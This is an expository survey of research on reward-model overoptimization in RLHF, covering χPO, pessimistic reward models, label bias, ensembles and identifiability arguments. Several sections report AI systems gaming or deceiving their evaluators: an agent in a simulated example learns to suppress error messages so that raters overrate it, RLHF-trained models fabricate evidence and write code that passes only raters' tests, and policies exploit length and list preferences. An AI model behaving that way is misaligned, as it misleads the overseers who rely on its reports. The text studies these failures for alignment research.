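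χPO's new formula requires a much larger reward gap than DPO's before the policy makes a response far more common. For a response to become 100 times as likely as under the reference policy, its reward must exceed that of a response whose probability stays the same by 4.6β under DPO and by about 104β under χPO.

Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference between DPO and χPO with an example that has one safe response and two rare ones. In a version with 1,000 comparisons, the reference policy gives the safe response half the time and each rare response once in 2,000 times. The safe response is worth 0.5, one rare response is worth 1, and all other responses are worth 0. The learner chooses between two reward functions that differ only in which rare response they treat as the good one. About 14% of datasets contain neither rare response, so both functions fit equally well and the learner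 may pick the wrong one. If it does, DPO at β = 0.05 gives the worthless rare response 96% of the time. With the same wrong reward, χPO gives that response 0.5% of the time and the safe response more than 99% of the time.

### What the guarantee assumes

Their Theorem 3.1 applies under four conditions:

- Raters' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, with a true reward between 0 and some maximum R.
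- Both responses in every pair come from the reference policy.
- The set of policies that training can produce includes the best policy under the penalty and the true reward. This is realizability, and Huang and colleagues show that it is equivalent to assuming that the reward model can represent the true reward.
- The reward gaps implied by every policy in this set stay below a limit V.

The proof also assumes that the set has a finite number of members, N, and that training finds the exact optimum. With probability at least 1 − δ and a well-chosen β, the learned policy then falls short of any chosen comparison policy by at most a constant times

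V · e^(2R) · √( C · log(N/δ) / n )

where C is the coverage coefficient of the comparison policy. Halving the loss therefore takes four times as many comparisons. The rate is more informative than the size of the bound, because the number of comparisons needed for a given loss grows with e^(4R). If the best response is worth 5 points more than the worst, this factor alone is almost 500 million.

When raters' preferences violate the Bradley–Terry condition, the data can lack the information needed to find a good policy. For example, raters may prefer one response to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. No reward function can describe such a cycle, so the goal becomes a policy that no other policy beats on average. Huang and colleagues prove that good coverage of such a policy is then not enough. They construct two cases that no algorithm can reliably tell apart, even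 when those two are the only possibilities. For any number of comparisons, the algorithm's policy falls short by at least 1/8 in one of them, on a scale that measures how far other policies can beat it.

### Tests on summaries

Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts and summaries, using a billion-parameter language model and about 93,000 comparisons. GPT-4o judged the resulting summaries against those in the dataset.

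| β | Epochs | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

χPO held up far better under weak penalties and repeated training. Because both methods learned from the same comparisons, the collapse of DPO to 0.5% was not inevitable given the data. At DPO's usual settings, a β of 0.05 and one epoch, the two methods performed about equally well, so χPO mainly protected against bad settings rather than raising the best result.

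The experiment also departed from the theory. Huang and colleagues found the original formula unstable in training and searched over two extra parameters for χPO. In five of the six settings, the parameters they list appear to give a weaker penalty than chi-squared.

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) implemented χPO themselves in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* and found a smaller benefit. On TL;DR, χPO beat human summaries 39.2% of the time, compared with 38.8% for DPO. On completing film reviews with positive sentiment, it scored 92.8, compared with 95.0 for DPO.

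### When the comparisons come from another model

Developers often reuse comparisons of responses that other models wrote. This violates the condition that both responses come from the reference policy, so staying close to that policy no longer means staying close to the data.

*Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) describes two types of reward hacking in which chance can mislead training. In Type I, a poor response that rarely appears in the data is preferred by chance, and training makes the model give it often. In Type II, a good response that rarely appears in the data is rejected by chance, and training makes the model give it rarely, even though the initial model gave it often.

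They prove that both failures can occur with three possible responses. In the Type I case, the data cover the best response well but contain only one comparison involving the poor one. DPO loses more than 0.15 of reward with at least 10% probability, whatever the dataset size or penalty weight. χPO can fail in the same way when β is at most 1/3. In the Type II case, the initial model is already the best available policy, and training lowers its reward by more than 0.1, again with at least 10% probability. χPO can also fail in this way when β is at most 1. Neither result contradicts Theorem 3.1, because the comparisons do not come from the reference policy.

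Rashidinejad and Tian also criticize the example with two rare responses, in which DPO changes the probabilities of responses that never appear in the data. They argue that this result would not hold under gradient-based training. Their own examples are not open to this objection because the misleading response appears once in the data.

Pessimism towards poorly covered responses addresses Type I reward hacking. It does not prevent Type II, because it guarantees only a policy as good as the best one the data cover well, and the initial model may be better than that. Rashidinejad and Tian therefore combine a pessimistic objective with a rule that gradually adjusts preference labels so that comparisons with little support stop influencing training. Models trained this way scored up to 13.0 points higher than models trained with DPO on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of how well models follow instructions.

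### Making the reward model itself pessimistic

Xu and colleagues apply pessimism to the reward model instead of the policy. They first train an ordinary reward model, then fine-tune it to lower the scores of the responses it would select by best-of-64 sampling, relative to those of the reference policy's responses. The fine-tuning must also keep the loss on the original comparisons low, which prevents it from lowering scores that the data support. They then train the language model against the fine-tuned reward model.

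They tested this on TL;DR with PPO. The table shows how often a judge model preferred the policy's summaries to those written by people.

| Reward model | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 7.2% |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 40.8% |

Without a KL penalty, the ordinary reward model led to a collapse but the pessimistic one did not, although both learned from the same comparisons. This is strong evidence that the collapse came from scores the data did not support. If raters had clearly favoured the bad summaries, lowering those summaries' scores would have increased the loss on the comparisons, which would have limited how far the fine-tuning lowered them.

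But the gain over standard practice was only 0.6 percentage points, because an ordinary reward model with a KL penalty already reached 40.2%. The gain was larger on the film reviews, where the pessimistic method scored 98.3 and DPO, the best alternative, scored 95.0. Xu and colleagues used only about a quarter of the usual data for that task, and the model that labeled the comparisons also scored the results. So the test had scarce data and no label bias, the conditions that suit pessimism best.

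### Fresh labels for the current policy

If overoptimization results from poor coverage, new comparisons of the optimized policy's own responses should reduce it. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi tested this over four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025). In each round, the current policy wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, and a gold model with 7 billion parameters labeled them. The researchers then trained a new reward model with 70 million parameters and optimized a policy against it with PPO.

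The gap between the proxy and gold scores narrowed from round to round. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy moved more than about 200 nats from the reference policy. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at those distances, provided each round's policy restarted from the reference policy. Most methods improved little after the third round, and a small amount of overoptimization remained after the fourth.

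The experiment also compared ways of using the labels. Training each reward model on all the comparisons collected so far worked best, but training on only the latest 1,000 still did much better than the first round, which also used 1,000. So the location of the data mattered as well as the amount. This supports the coverage explanation, though new locations can also reduce class error.

Fresh labels did not help every policy recover. When Wolf and colleagues continued training the previous round's policy instead of starting again, its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. They attribute this to a loss of variety in the policy's responses, which a better reward model can't easily restore.

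The remaining overoptimization could come from having only 4,000 comparisons in total or from reward models 100 times smaller than the gold model. The labels were unbiased, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments, but human raters could repeat the same mistakes in each new round.

### The realizability assumption

The guarantees for pessimism assume that the reward model can represent the true reward exactly, and critics can object that this rules out class error in advance. Huang and colleagues call the assumption "standard" and interpret it as requiring a sufficiently expressive policy class. Xu and colleagues, whose theorem also needs it, call it standard too. Neither paper defends it at length, but the natural defence is that a large language model is flexible enough to represent almost any pattern in raters' choices.

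*Pointwise or Pairwise*, by Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), makes the assumption easier to accept. It studies models that learn from differences between the rewards of responses to the same prompt. Any part of the reward that depends only on the prompt cancels out, so the model only needs to represent what distinguishes the responses. The paper's proofs cover numerical rewards rather than raters' choices, but the same cancellation occurs in the Bradley–Terry model.

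*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that researchers generally make the gold model much larger than the proxies because human preferences are too complex for a finite network to capture. Such experiments may therefore violate realizability, the assumption that the proxy can represent the gold reward exactly, by design.

Greater flexibility also weakens the guarantee. The bound in Theorem 3.1 grows with the logarithm of the number of policies that training could produce. A model with a billion 16-bit parameters has up to 2^(16 billion) possible settings, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 11 billion. By this count, the bound is not useful until there are many billions of comparisons. Networks probably need far fewer in practice, but the theorem does not show this. For rewards that are not linear in their parameters, the error bound of Zhu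 and colleagues includes a term that does not vanish as data accumulate, even when the model can represent the true reward. They leave open the problem of removing this term.

Even a perfectly flexible model would eliminate only class error, leaving label bias in place. These theorems don't account for label bias because they use the same reward to generate the raters' choices and to judge the final policy. If raters overrate padding, a more flexible reward model reproduces their error more accurately. In the earlier example, where the reference policy gives the concise response A and the padded response B equally often, always giving B has a coverage coefficient of only 2. Theorem 3.1 then guarantees a policy that raters would like almost as much as always giving B, and the recommended penalty shrinks as their mistaken choices accumulate.

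## The case that overoptimization comes from a wrong target

The opposing view is that optimization can go wrong even with unlimited comparisons, because raters' choices imply a different reward from the one developers intend. The main theoretical argument for this view shows that no method of processing the comparisons, including pessimistic ones, can rule out this failure.

### Two worlds with the same labels

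In the earlier example, raters choose the longer response B over the concise response A 60% of the time, which implies that B is worth 0.4 points more. At least two worlds could produce these choices. In the Padding world, B's extra text is worthless and raters mistake it for thoroughness. In the Substance world, the extra text is useful and raters judge it correctly.

| World | Intended reward of A | Intended reward of B | Raters' bias towards B | B's lead according to raters' choices |
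|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padding | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Substance | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0 | 0.4 |

The general argument has four steps:

1. Let r₁ and r₂ be the intended rewards in two worlds and b₁ and b₂ the raters' biases. Suppose that r₁ + b₁ = r₂ + b₂, so the label reward is the same in both.
2. Under the Bradley–Terry model, raters' choices depend only on the label reward. Every possible dataset of n comparisons is therefore equally likely in both worlds.
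3. A learning algorithm turns a dataset, perhaps with the help of random numbers, into a policy. It therefore produces any given policy with the same probability in both worlds.
4. Let L₁(π) and L₂(π) be the amounts by which policy π falls short of the best policy in each world, and let D be the smallest value of L₁(π) + L₂(π) for any policy. The algorithm's average losses in the two worlds add up to at least D, so at least one of them is D/2 or more.

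D depends on the two intended rewards and not on n. In the example, a policy that gives response B with probability q loses 0.4q in the Padding world and 0.4(1 − q) in the Substance world. These losses add up to 0.4, so every algorithm loses at least 0.2 on average in at least one of the worlds, however large n is.

Pessimism is one such algorithm. With enough data it picks B, which is right in the Substance world and loses 0.4 in the Padding world. An algorithm that always kept A would have the opposite results. Letting the algorithm choose which pairs raters compare doesn't help, because they would give the same answers in both worlds. Testing the reward model on held-out comparisons doesn't help either, because its accuracy would be the same in both.

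*Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for algorithms that collect labels as they learn. In each of K rounds, M raters compare the current policy's output with a reference policy's. Let ω be a cap on the total deviation, over all rounds, of any one rater's choice probabilities from the ideal ones. In the worst case, an algorithm's total loss is at least on the order of √(K/M) or ω, whichever is larger. Hiring more raters reduces only the √(K/M) term. In the Padding world, raters choose B 60% of the time instead of 40%, so ω grows by 0.2 with every comparison of A and B.

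### Older forms of the argument

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, apply similar reasoning to any attempt to infer what people want from what they do. They explain behaviour with a reward function and a "planner", meaning everything that turns a person's goals into actions, including biases and mistakes. Any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner. For example, someone who pursues a goal competently acts exactly like someone who has the opposite goal and gets every decision backwards.

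Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour fails, because the backwards explanation is about as simple as the sensible one. Some absurd explanations are even simpler, such as that the person wants nothing and just happens to act this way. These claims are only semi-formal, since the simplicity of an explanation depends on the programming language used to measure it. They conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions" about people's goals or their mistakes, which it can't get from observing behaviour.

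*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) contains a similar theorem about agents that observe a possibly false reward signal. Its example is a robot that records high reward while standing in the shower. The robot does badly by staying there if the shower corrupts the signal, and by leaving to bake cakes if the shower reward was real and the cake reward was false. The paper calls this result unsurprising, because allowing every kind of corruption removes any connection between the observed reward and the true one. The argument from the Padding and Substance worlds assumes much less, only that one particular bias is possible.

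### A version with an error

In *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, Gaikwad (2025) gives a two-world argument in which the guaranteed loss shrinks as the amount of data grows. The derivation appears to contain an error, and correcting it makes the conclusion more pessimistic.

In Gaikwad's setup, a fraction α of prompts are "hard", and the two worlds have opposite rewards on them. Raters favour the truly better response to a hard prompt with probability 1/2 + ε in the plus world and 1/2 − ε in the minus world. The amount of reward at stake on hard prompts is γ. After n queries, according to Gaikwad, the worst-case loss is at least

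(γ/4) · e^(−nακ), where κ = 4ε · atanh(2ε)

The exponential comes from assuming that each label on a hard prompt provides κ nats of information about which world is real. With two possible responses, a label provides none. Suppose A is better in the plus world, so raters choose A with probability 1/2 + ε. In the minus world B is better, and raters choose B with probability 1/2 − ε, which means they again choose A with probability 1/2 + ε. The labels therefore have the same distribution in both worlds.

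The inequality still holds, but it is far too weak. By the four steps above, the worst-case loss is always at least γ/2. With α = 0.05, ε = 0.1 and 1,000 queries, Gaikwad's formula gives a lower bound of only about 0.004γ.

The same error undermines Gaikwad's proposed remedy, an oracle that flags the hard prompts. The learner is supposed to collect labels on flagged prompts and identify the world by majority vote. With the same α and ε, about 4,600 queries should reduce the loss to 1% of γ. But the majority favours A in both worlds, so the vote can't tell them apart. The vote would work only if the learner could see whether each label favoured the better response, in which case it would not need the vote. The learner needs some evidence of whether raters are wrong, as well as knowing where they might be.

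### Which biases raters are likely to share

The argument shows that label bias would be undetectable from the labels, but not that raters are biased. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, survey the likely sources of such bias. They call a problem tractable if better methods could address it within RLHF, and fundamental if overcoming it would take a method that is no longer RLHF. They describe the distinction as soft.

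| Problem | Classification | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Raters make careless mistakes | Tractable, but a marginal case | Better working conditions and quality checks would help |
| Raters are unrepresentative or have harmful opinions | Tractable | Developers can select and train raters better |
| Raters see only part of what happened | Tractable | Developers can show them everything the policy observed |
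| Raters can't judge difficult tasks | Fundamental | Human ability is limited |
| Outputs can mislead raters | Fundamental | People remain fallible, especially when training exploits their errors |

As evidence that people struggle to evaluate difficult tasks, Casper and colleagues cite a study in which people checking summaries missed over half of the critical errors even with unlimited time. They also cite evidence that programmers overlook security flaws in code written with AI assistance. Such errors matter most if raters err in the same direction. Even careless mistakes can share a direction, since raters who look for text that satisfies certain constraints may all come to prefer evasive answers.

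Comparisons can also produce a wrong ranking when raters overlook something. In an example from Casper and colleagues, raters always value type A answers at 1. They value type B answers at 10 when they notice the benefit, which happens 40% of the time, and at 0 otherwise. Raters therefore choose A in 60% of comparisons, and the Bradley–Terry model places A about 0.4 points above B, no matter how many comparisons they make. If the same raters gave numerical scores, B would average 4 and A would average 1, though Casper and colleagues note that people often calibrate such scores poorly.

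Developers usually evaluate the finished policy by human approval too, so their evaluation tends to share the errors of the training labels. This limits what researchers can learn about label bias from the best-known overoptimization experiments. In OpenAI's summarization experiment, the labelers noticed the decline, so a bias that they all shared can't explain it. The gold-model experiments had no label bias by design. Evidence of label bias has to come from settings where researchers know something that raters don't.

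### Raters who see only part of the work

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) models such a setting mathematically. Raters see an observation, such as a log file, instead of everything an AI agent did. Each rater has beliefs about what could have produced the observation, and judges it by the average reward over those possibilities. If every sequence of events produces exactly one observation, a reward model trained on unlimited comparisons learns this average instead of the true reward.

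One of their examples is an agent that installs graphics drivers and then a software package called CUDA. Installing the drivers earns 1 point. If the CUDA installation succeeds, the total is 11. If it fails visibly, the total is −4. The agent can also suppress error messages, and a hidden failure costs a further r points. When a hidden failure occurs, the log is identical to that of an agent that installed the drivers and stopped. A rater who sees this log suspects a hidden failure with probability h, and therefore values it at

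(1 − h) · 1 + h · (−4 − r) = 1 − h(5 + r)

Hiding a failure looks better than admitting it when this exceeds −4, that is, when h is below 5/(5 + r). The table uses r = 1, h = 0.5 and a 50% chance that the installation succeeds.

| Strategy | True average reward | Average reward according to raters |
|---|---|---|
| Install CUDA and show any errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install CUDA and hide any errors | 3.0 | 4.5 |
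| Stop after the drivers | 1.0 | −2.0 |

Training therefore teaches the agent to hide errors, even though raters dislike hidden errors and suspect them half the time. A rater comparing the log of a visible failure with the log of a hidden failure would choose the second log 88% of the time. Collecting more comparisons would only measure this preference more precisely.

Greater suspicion prevents this deception but can cause a different failure. Suppose h is 0.9 and the installation succeeds only 10% of the time. The agent should stop after the drivers, which earns 1 point, because attempting the installation earns −2.5 on average. But raters assign a value of −4.4 to the log of an agent that stopped, so the agent learns to attempt the installation and show the likely failure.

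Lang and colleagues call these two failures deceptive inflation and overjustification. A policy shows deceptive inflation if raters overestimate it more than they would the best policy, and it looks better to them as a result. It shows overjustification if it reduces the raters' underestimation by giving up true reward. They prove that at least one of these failures must occur when training on such feedback produces a policy that is worse than the true best one but looks better to raters. A policy's apparent reward equals its true reward plus the average overestimation minus the average underestimation. If the trained policy has higher apparent reward and lower true reward than the best policy, its overestimation must be higher or its underestimation lower.

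Raters in the model are perfectly consistent with their own beliefs, but they make mistakes because those beliefs don't match how the trained agent behaves. Lang and colleagues show that an ideal reasoner who knew the exact policy would judge its average reward correctly, but they call this case unrealistic. They confirmed the predictions by simulating these small examples with synthetic raters, which doesn't measure how often the same failures occur in large language models.

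### Approval without correctness

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested the idea with real people on two tasks that have known answers. In one, a language model answered questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. In the other, it wrote programs for difficult coding problems.

The researchers trained models with 7 billion parameters using PPO. For the questions, they used either a reward model trained on human judgements of similar arguments or a general one trained on preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. For programming, they rewarded a program only for passing the problem's two easiest tests, because their raters usually checked programs with two or three simple tests.

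They then hired 35 people to judge each answer within three minutes and 10 students to judge each program within ten minutes. The raters could consult the passage or run the program, and earned more for correct judgements. They didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF. In this table, the false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that raters accepted, measured on problems that both models got wrong.

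| Task and reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. The trained question-answering model invented or selectively quoted evidence more convincingly. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the raters' own tests. In one example, its program passed every test that raters wrote but only 27% of the full set, compared with 58% for the earlier model's program.

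Error rates rose for at least 71% of raters in every setting, so a few gullible raters don't explain the results. Raters also spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so lack of effort doesn't explain them either. As a control, Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness. These models became more accurate, and their wrong outputs misled raters far less often.

### A dispute over the question-answering results

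*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts) challenges the study's results based on a partial rerun. It reports that the reward models never saw the passages and that the language model saw only the first few hundred tokens, which left out the information needed to answer about 87% of the questions. Neither model could do much to favour correct answers, so training could mainly make the arguments sound more convincing.

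The critics repeated the training with the general reward model and a newer language model that could handle long texts, and gave both models the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. When they removed the passages but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. They did not repeat the human evaluation, and they accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

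*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* presents its setup as standard practice. Its authors' reply, printed in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a longer version of the critique, says that shortening inputs is common and that they withheld the passages from the task-specific reward model to imitate raters who lack the time to check long texts. This is a reasonable defence of withholding the passages from the reward model, but it doesn't explain why the language model also lacked them, which made it nearly impossible to earn reward by answering correctly.

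Given this critique, the question-answering results don't show that ordinary rater mistakes caused the training to go wrong, even though raters were misled. A reward model that never sees the passage can't represent whether an answer is correct, no matter how many comparisons it learns from. This is class error, and developers can remove it by supplying the missing text.

The programming result is better evidence for a wrong target. Wen and colleagues fitted no reward model for this task, so estimation error was zero and scarce comparisons can't explain the outcome. The reward also matched the raters' judgements fairly well, with a correlation of 0.59. This was close to the 0.63 between one rater and another, and higher than the 0.49 between the raters' judgements and true correctness. The critics found that about a third of the programming prompts had also been cut short, but they would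 be "somewhat surprised" if such problems explained most of the effect. The main weakness of this evidence is that the reward was a fixed rule based on two easy tests, and a reward model trained on human choices might have learned a better standard.

### The statistical reply

Someone who attributes overoptimization to scarce data can accept the two-world argument and still doubt that it describes most rater error, because much of that error is random. If a third of labels flip at random, a response that raters would choose 60% of the time wins about 53% of comparisons. It still wins more often than it loses, and about nine times as many comparisons are enough to detect its lead as reliably.

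A bias that raters share supports the argument only if it could be large enough to reverse a ranking. Suppose developers know that bias never changes a reward gap by more than b points. If raters' choices imply that B leads A by 0.4 and b is below 0.4, then B really is better. If b is 0.8, the true gap could be anywhere from −0.4 to 1.2. Choosing B 75% of the time then gives the best guarantee, an average loss of at most 0.3. Large gaps in the label reward can therefore be trustworthy even when small ones are not. But developers have to get b from knowledge of the raters, because they can't infer it from the comparisons. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that people have such knowledge, since people often agree about when someone else is acting irrationally.

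Better raters can supply the missing information directly. Raters who aren't swayed by padding would choose B 40% of the time in the Padding world and 60% of the time in the Substance world. A majority vote over only 100 of their comparisons would identify the right world about 98% of the time, which a million comparisons from the original raters could not do. Better raters can therefore correct for biases caused by carelessness, poor training or missing information, provided that developers can find raters without the bias and know that they have found them. The rerun of the question-answering experiment shows how much missing information can matter, since giving the models the full passage made training effective without any new human labels.

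Another option is to model the bias and correct for it. Lang and colleagues gave the learning algorithm the raters' exact beliefs in four simulated cases where standard training had failed. It found the best policy in three, though they attribute one of those successes to luck. It failed in the CUDA example with a 50% chance of a successful installation and h = 0.5, in which the trained agent hides every error.

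Knowing the raters' beliefs doesn't solve this case, because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. The comparisons therefore determine only an average of the rewards for these two kinds of success. A reward function that greatly favours success with error messages suppressed fits the raters' choices as well as the true one does. This is the two-world problem again, even though the algorithm has an exact model of the raters' bias. Lang and colleagues prove that when no such ambiguity exists, small mistakes about the raters' beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred reward.

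These replies are weakest for the two problems that Casper and colleagues call fundamental. If nobody can judge a task reliably, developers have no better raters to turn to. If training makes outputs more persuasive, the bias can grow as optimization continues, and the same people would favor those outputs again when giving new labels. The programming raters made more mistakes when judging the trained model's code, even though they worked slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests.

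Tools that help raters may narrow this gap. Wen and colleagues list several, including AI-written critiques, automatically generated tests and debates between models, but they noted in 2024 that researchers had rarely tested such tools on subtle, misleading errors. They tested one possible aid, a probe that uses a model's internal activity to detect wrong programs. A similar method had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but the probe did little better than chance on the model trained with RLHF.

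## Whether uncertainty estimates can see errors that all reward models share

Pessimism requires a measure of how uncertain each reward estimate is. Instead of using a confidence set, developers usually train several reward models, called an ensemble, and measure how much their scores disagree. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of such methods, says the methods are meant to measure the uncertainty that comes from limited human feedback. This covers estimation error. But disagreement can reveal an error only if some members of the ensemble avoid it, so it does not reveal shared errors, which every member makes in the same direction.

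### From several scores to one

The simplest way to combine the scores is to average them. Worst-case optimization takes the lowest score instead. A variance penalty starts from the average and subtracts the variance multiplied by a weight k. Suppose eight of ten reward models give a response 2 points and the other two give it −1. The average is 1.4, the lowest score is −1 and the variance is 1.44, so with k = 0.5 the penalized score is 0.68.

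Combining the ensemble members' scores requires a common zero point, which comparisons don't supply. One member might score every response to a prompt five points lower than the others, and the worst-case rule would then always return that member's score. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, prevent this with a small training penalty that pulls the two scores in each comparison towards a sum of zero.

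Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that one formula connects all three rules. They replace the single score with a distribution of possible rewards for each response, which an ensemble approximates. An imaginary adversary may then shift probability towards the low scores, but pays τ times the KL divergence between the shifted distribution and the original. The lowest total the adversary can reach is

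r̃ = −τ · log( average of e^(−R/τ) )

where R is a member's score and the average is over the members. A large τ makes shifting expensive, so the formula approaches the plain average. As τ approaches zero, it approaches the lowest score. If the scores are normally distributed, it equals the average minus the variance divided by 2τ, which is the variance penalty with k = 1/(2τ).

For the ten scores above, the results are:

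| τ | Unifying formula | Variance penalty with k = 1/(2τ) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.32 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | −0.20 | −0.04 |
| 0.2 | −0.68 | −2.20 |

At τ = 1, the adversary raises the weight of the two dissenting members from 20% to 83%. At τ = 0.2, the variance-penalized score falls below −1, the lowest score any member gave, because the scores form two clusters and are far from normally distributed.

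Hahami and colleagues propose setting τ equal to the strength of the KL penalty on the policy, which would remove the need to tune k, though they note that the two need not be equal. Past practice was very different. One experiment described below used a KL penalty of 0.01 and a k of 0.1, whereas the proposed default would have made k 50. Hahami and colleagues' paper contains no experiments, so it doesn't show which setting works better.

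If all ten members give the response 2 points, the formula returns exactly 2 for every τ. No choice of rule or weight makes an ensemble's reward for a response lower than the score its members agree on. Hahami and colleagues write that the adjusted reward is "only as informative as the posterior", the distribution that goes into the formula.

### Success against a synthetic standard

Coste, Anwar and colleagues tested all three rules in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They followed the gold-model design of Gao and colleagues, with a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. The five members of each ensemble started from the same pretrained model and learned from the same comparisons. They differed only in the random seed, which determined the starting values of the final layer and the order of the data. In some experiments, the researchers flipped 25%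 of the labels at random to imitate disagreement among human raters.

With best-of-n sampling up to 12,500 responses, the worst-case rule and the variance penalty eliminated overoptimization. Final gold scores were about 30% higher than with single reward models when the labels were clean, and up to about 75% higher when they were noisy. Plain averaging also raised final scores, but overoptimization still occurred when the labels were noisy.

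With PPO, the worst-case rule and the variance penalty reduced overoptimization, and adding a KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it without notably reducing performance. A single reward model needed a KL penalty 20 times as large to eliminate overoptimization, which substantially lowered performance. With noisy labels, the variance among ensemble members grew about 2.5-fold when the policy optimized their average score, but only about 20% when it optimized the score with the variance penalty. So optimizing the average had moved the policy towards responses on which the members disagreed, and the variance penalty largely prevented this.

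These results show that much of the harmful error in this setting differed between members. Coste and colleagues state that the worst-case rule offers protection only if at least one member does not overestimate the true reward.

### Twenty-five reward models trained on human labels

Eisenstein and colleagues at Google tested ensembles on human labels. They pretrained five copies of the language model T5 from scratch at each of three sizes. The copies differed only in the random seed, which determined their initial parameters and the sample of pretraining text. The researchers then fine-tuned each copy with five further seeds, which gave 25 reward models for every size and task.

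Two of the tasks, summarizing Reddit posts from TL;DR and giving helpful replies in a dialogue, used human preferences. For the third, the reward models learned from labeled examples to judge whether one text supports another, then scored news summaries for consistency with the article. The table gives each group's average accuracy on held-out examples and the standard deviation across its 25 models.

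| Model size (parameters) | TL;DR | Helpfulness | Factual consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 65.8% ± 0.3 | 66.7% ± 0.7 | 86.7% ± 0.9 |
| 770 million | 69.3% ± 0.7 | 68.5% ± 0.4 | 88.3% ± 1.2 |
| 3 billion | 71.4% ± 0.8 | 69.2% ± 0.6 | 91.3% ± 0.5 |

The 25 models in each group were almost interchangeable by this test, but not under optimization. When one reward model selected the best of n responses, models from other pretraining runs scored its choices much lower than it did. Models from the same pretraining run scored those choices higher than models from other runs did, which suggests that they shared some of the selecting model's errors. On TL;DR and helpfulness, two models from different pretraining runs chose different responses from a set of 16 more than half the time. During reinforcement learning on TL;DR, agreement between the models fell further, especially under weak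 KL penalties.

Reward models trained for the same task can disagree on unfamiliar inputs. Eisenstein and colleagues call this underspecification, meaning that the training procedure gives reliable performance on familiar inputs but doesn't determine behaviour on unfamiliar ones. Biased raters can't explain the disagreement, because all the models for a task learned from the same labels. At least part of the error therefore depends on the training run, and combining models from different runs should reduce that part.

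On TL;DR, 3-billion-parameter reward models selected summaries by best-of-n sampling, and a larger T5 reward model compared these with the reference policy's summaries. Summaries chosen by a single reward model won 85.3% of the time on average. Averaging the scores of five models that differed only in their fine-tuning seed raised this to 87.3%, and averaging five from different pretraining runs raised it to 90%. The aggregation rule mattered little, though the average was usually at or near the top and the minimum did worse overall.

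Under reinforcement learning, the larger T5 model's scores eventually fell for many single reward models and many ensembles whose members shared a pretraining run. For ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs, the scores fell only when the members were of the smallest size. But the larger T5 model was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles, so it could share their errors. Scoring with PaLM 2, a language model that was not trained on those data, showed more overoptimization than scoring with the larger T5 model.

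### Exploits that every member rewarded

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked at what the policies had learned to write. They identified five changes that the ensemble of different pretraining runs did not prevent:

| Task | Change during reinforcement learning | Pattern in the preference data |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | The share of replies containing lists rose to about 50% | About 8% for preferred and rejected replies alike |
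| TL;DR | Summaries became twice as long | Preferred summaries were slightly longer |
| TL;DR | Copying from the post doubled | Preferred summaries copied slightly more |
| Factual consistency | Summaries became much shorter | No preference data |
| Factual consistency | Fewer summaries included numbers | No preference data |

Policies trained against individual members changed in the same ways, though the share of lists rose to about half with only three of the five members. Because the members generally rewarded these features, disagreement between their scores did not reveal the errors. The ensemble was about as easy to exploit in these ways as a single model.

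Much of the contrast with the synthetic experiment comes from the source of the labels. The synthetic labels were unbiased by design, and their random noise gave the reward models no common mistake to learn. Human raters can introduce such a mistake. In this case they slightly preferred longer summaries, which every reward model could learn from the data, and optimization then pushed summary length far beyond the lengths in the data.

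But rater bias doesn't account for all five changes. Preferred replies contained lists no more often than rejected ones, so the ensemble members must have learned to favour lists by generalizing from the data in a similar way. The factual consistency task is simpler to explain, because a summary that states less has less to get wrong. A reward for consistency alone therefore favours short summaries regardless of the seed. That reward omits part of what makes a summary useful, and more labels of the same kind would not add it.

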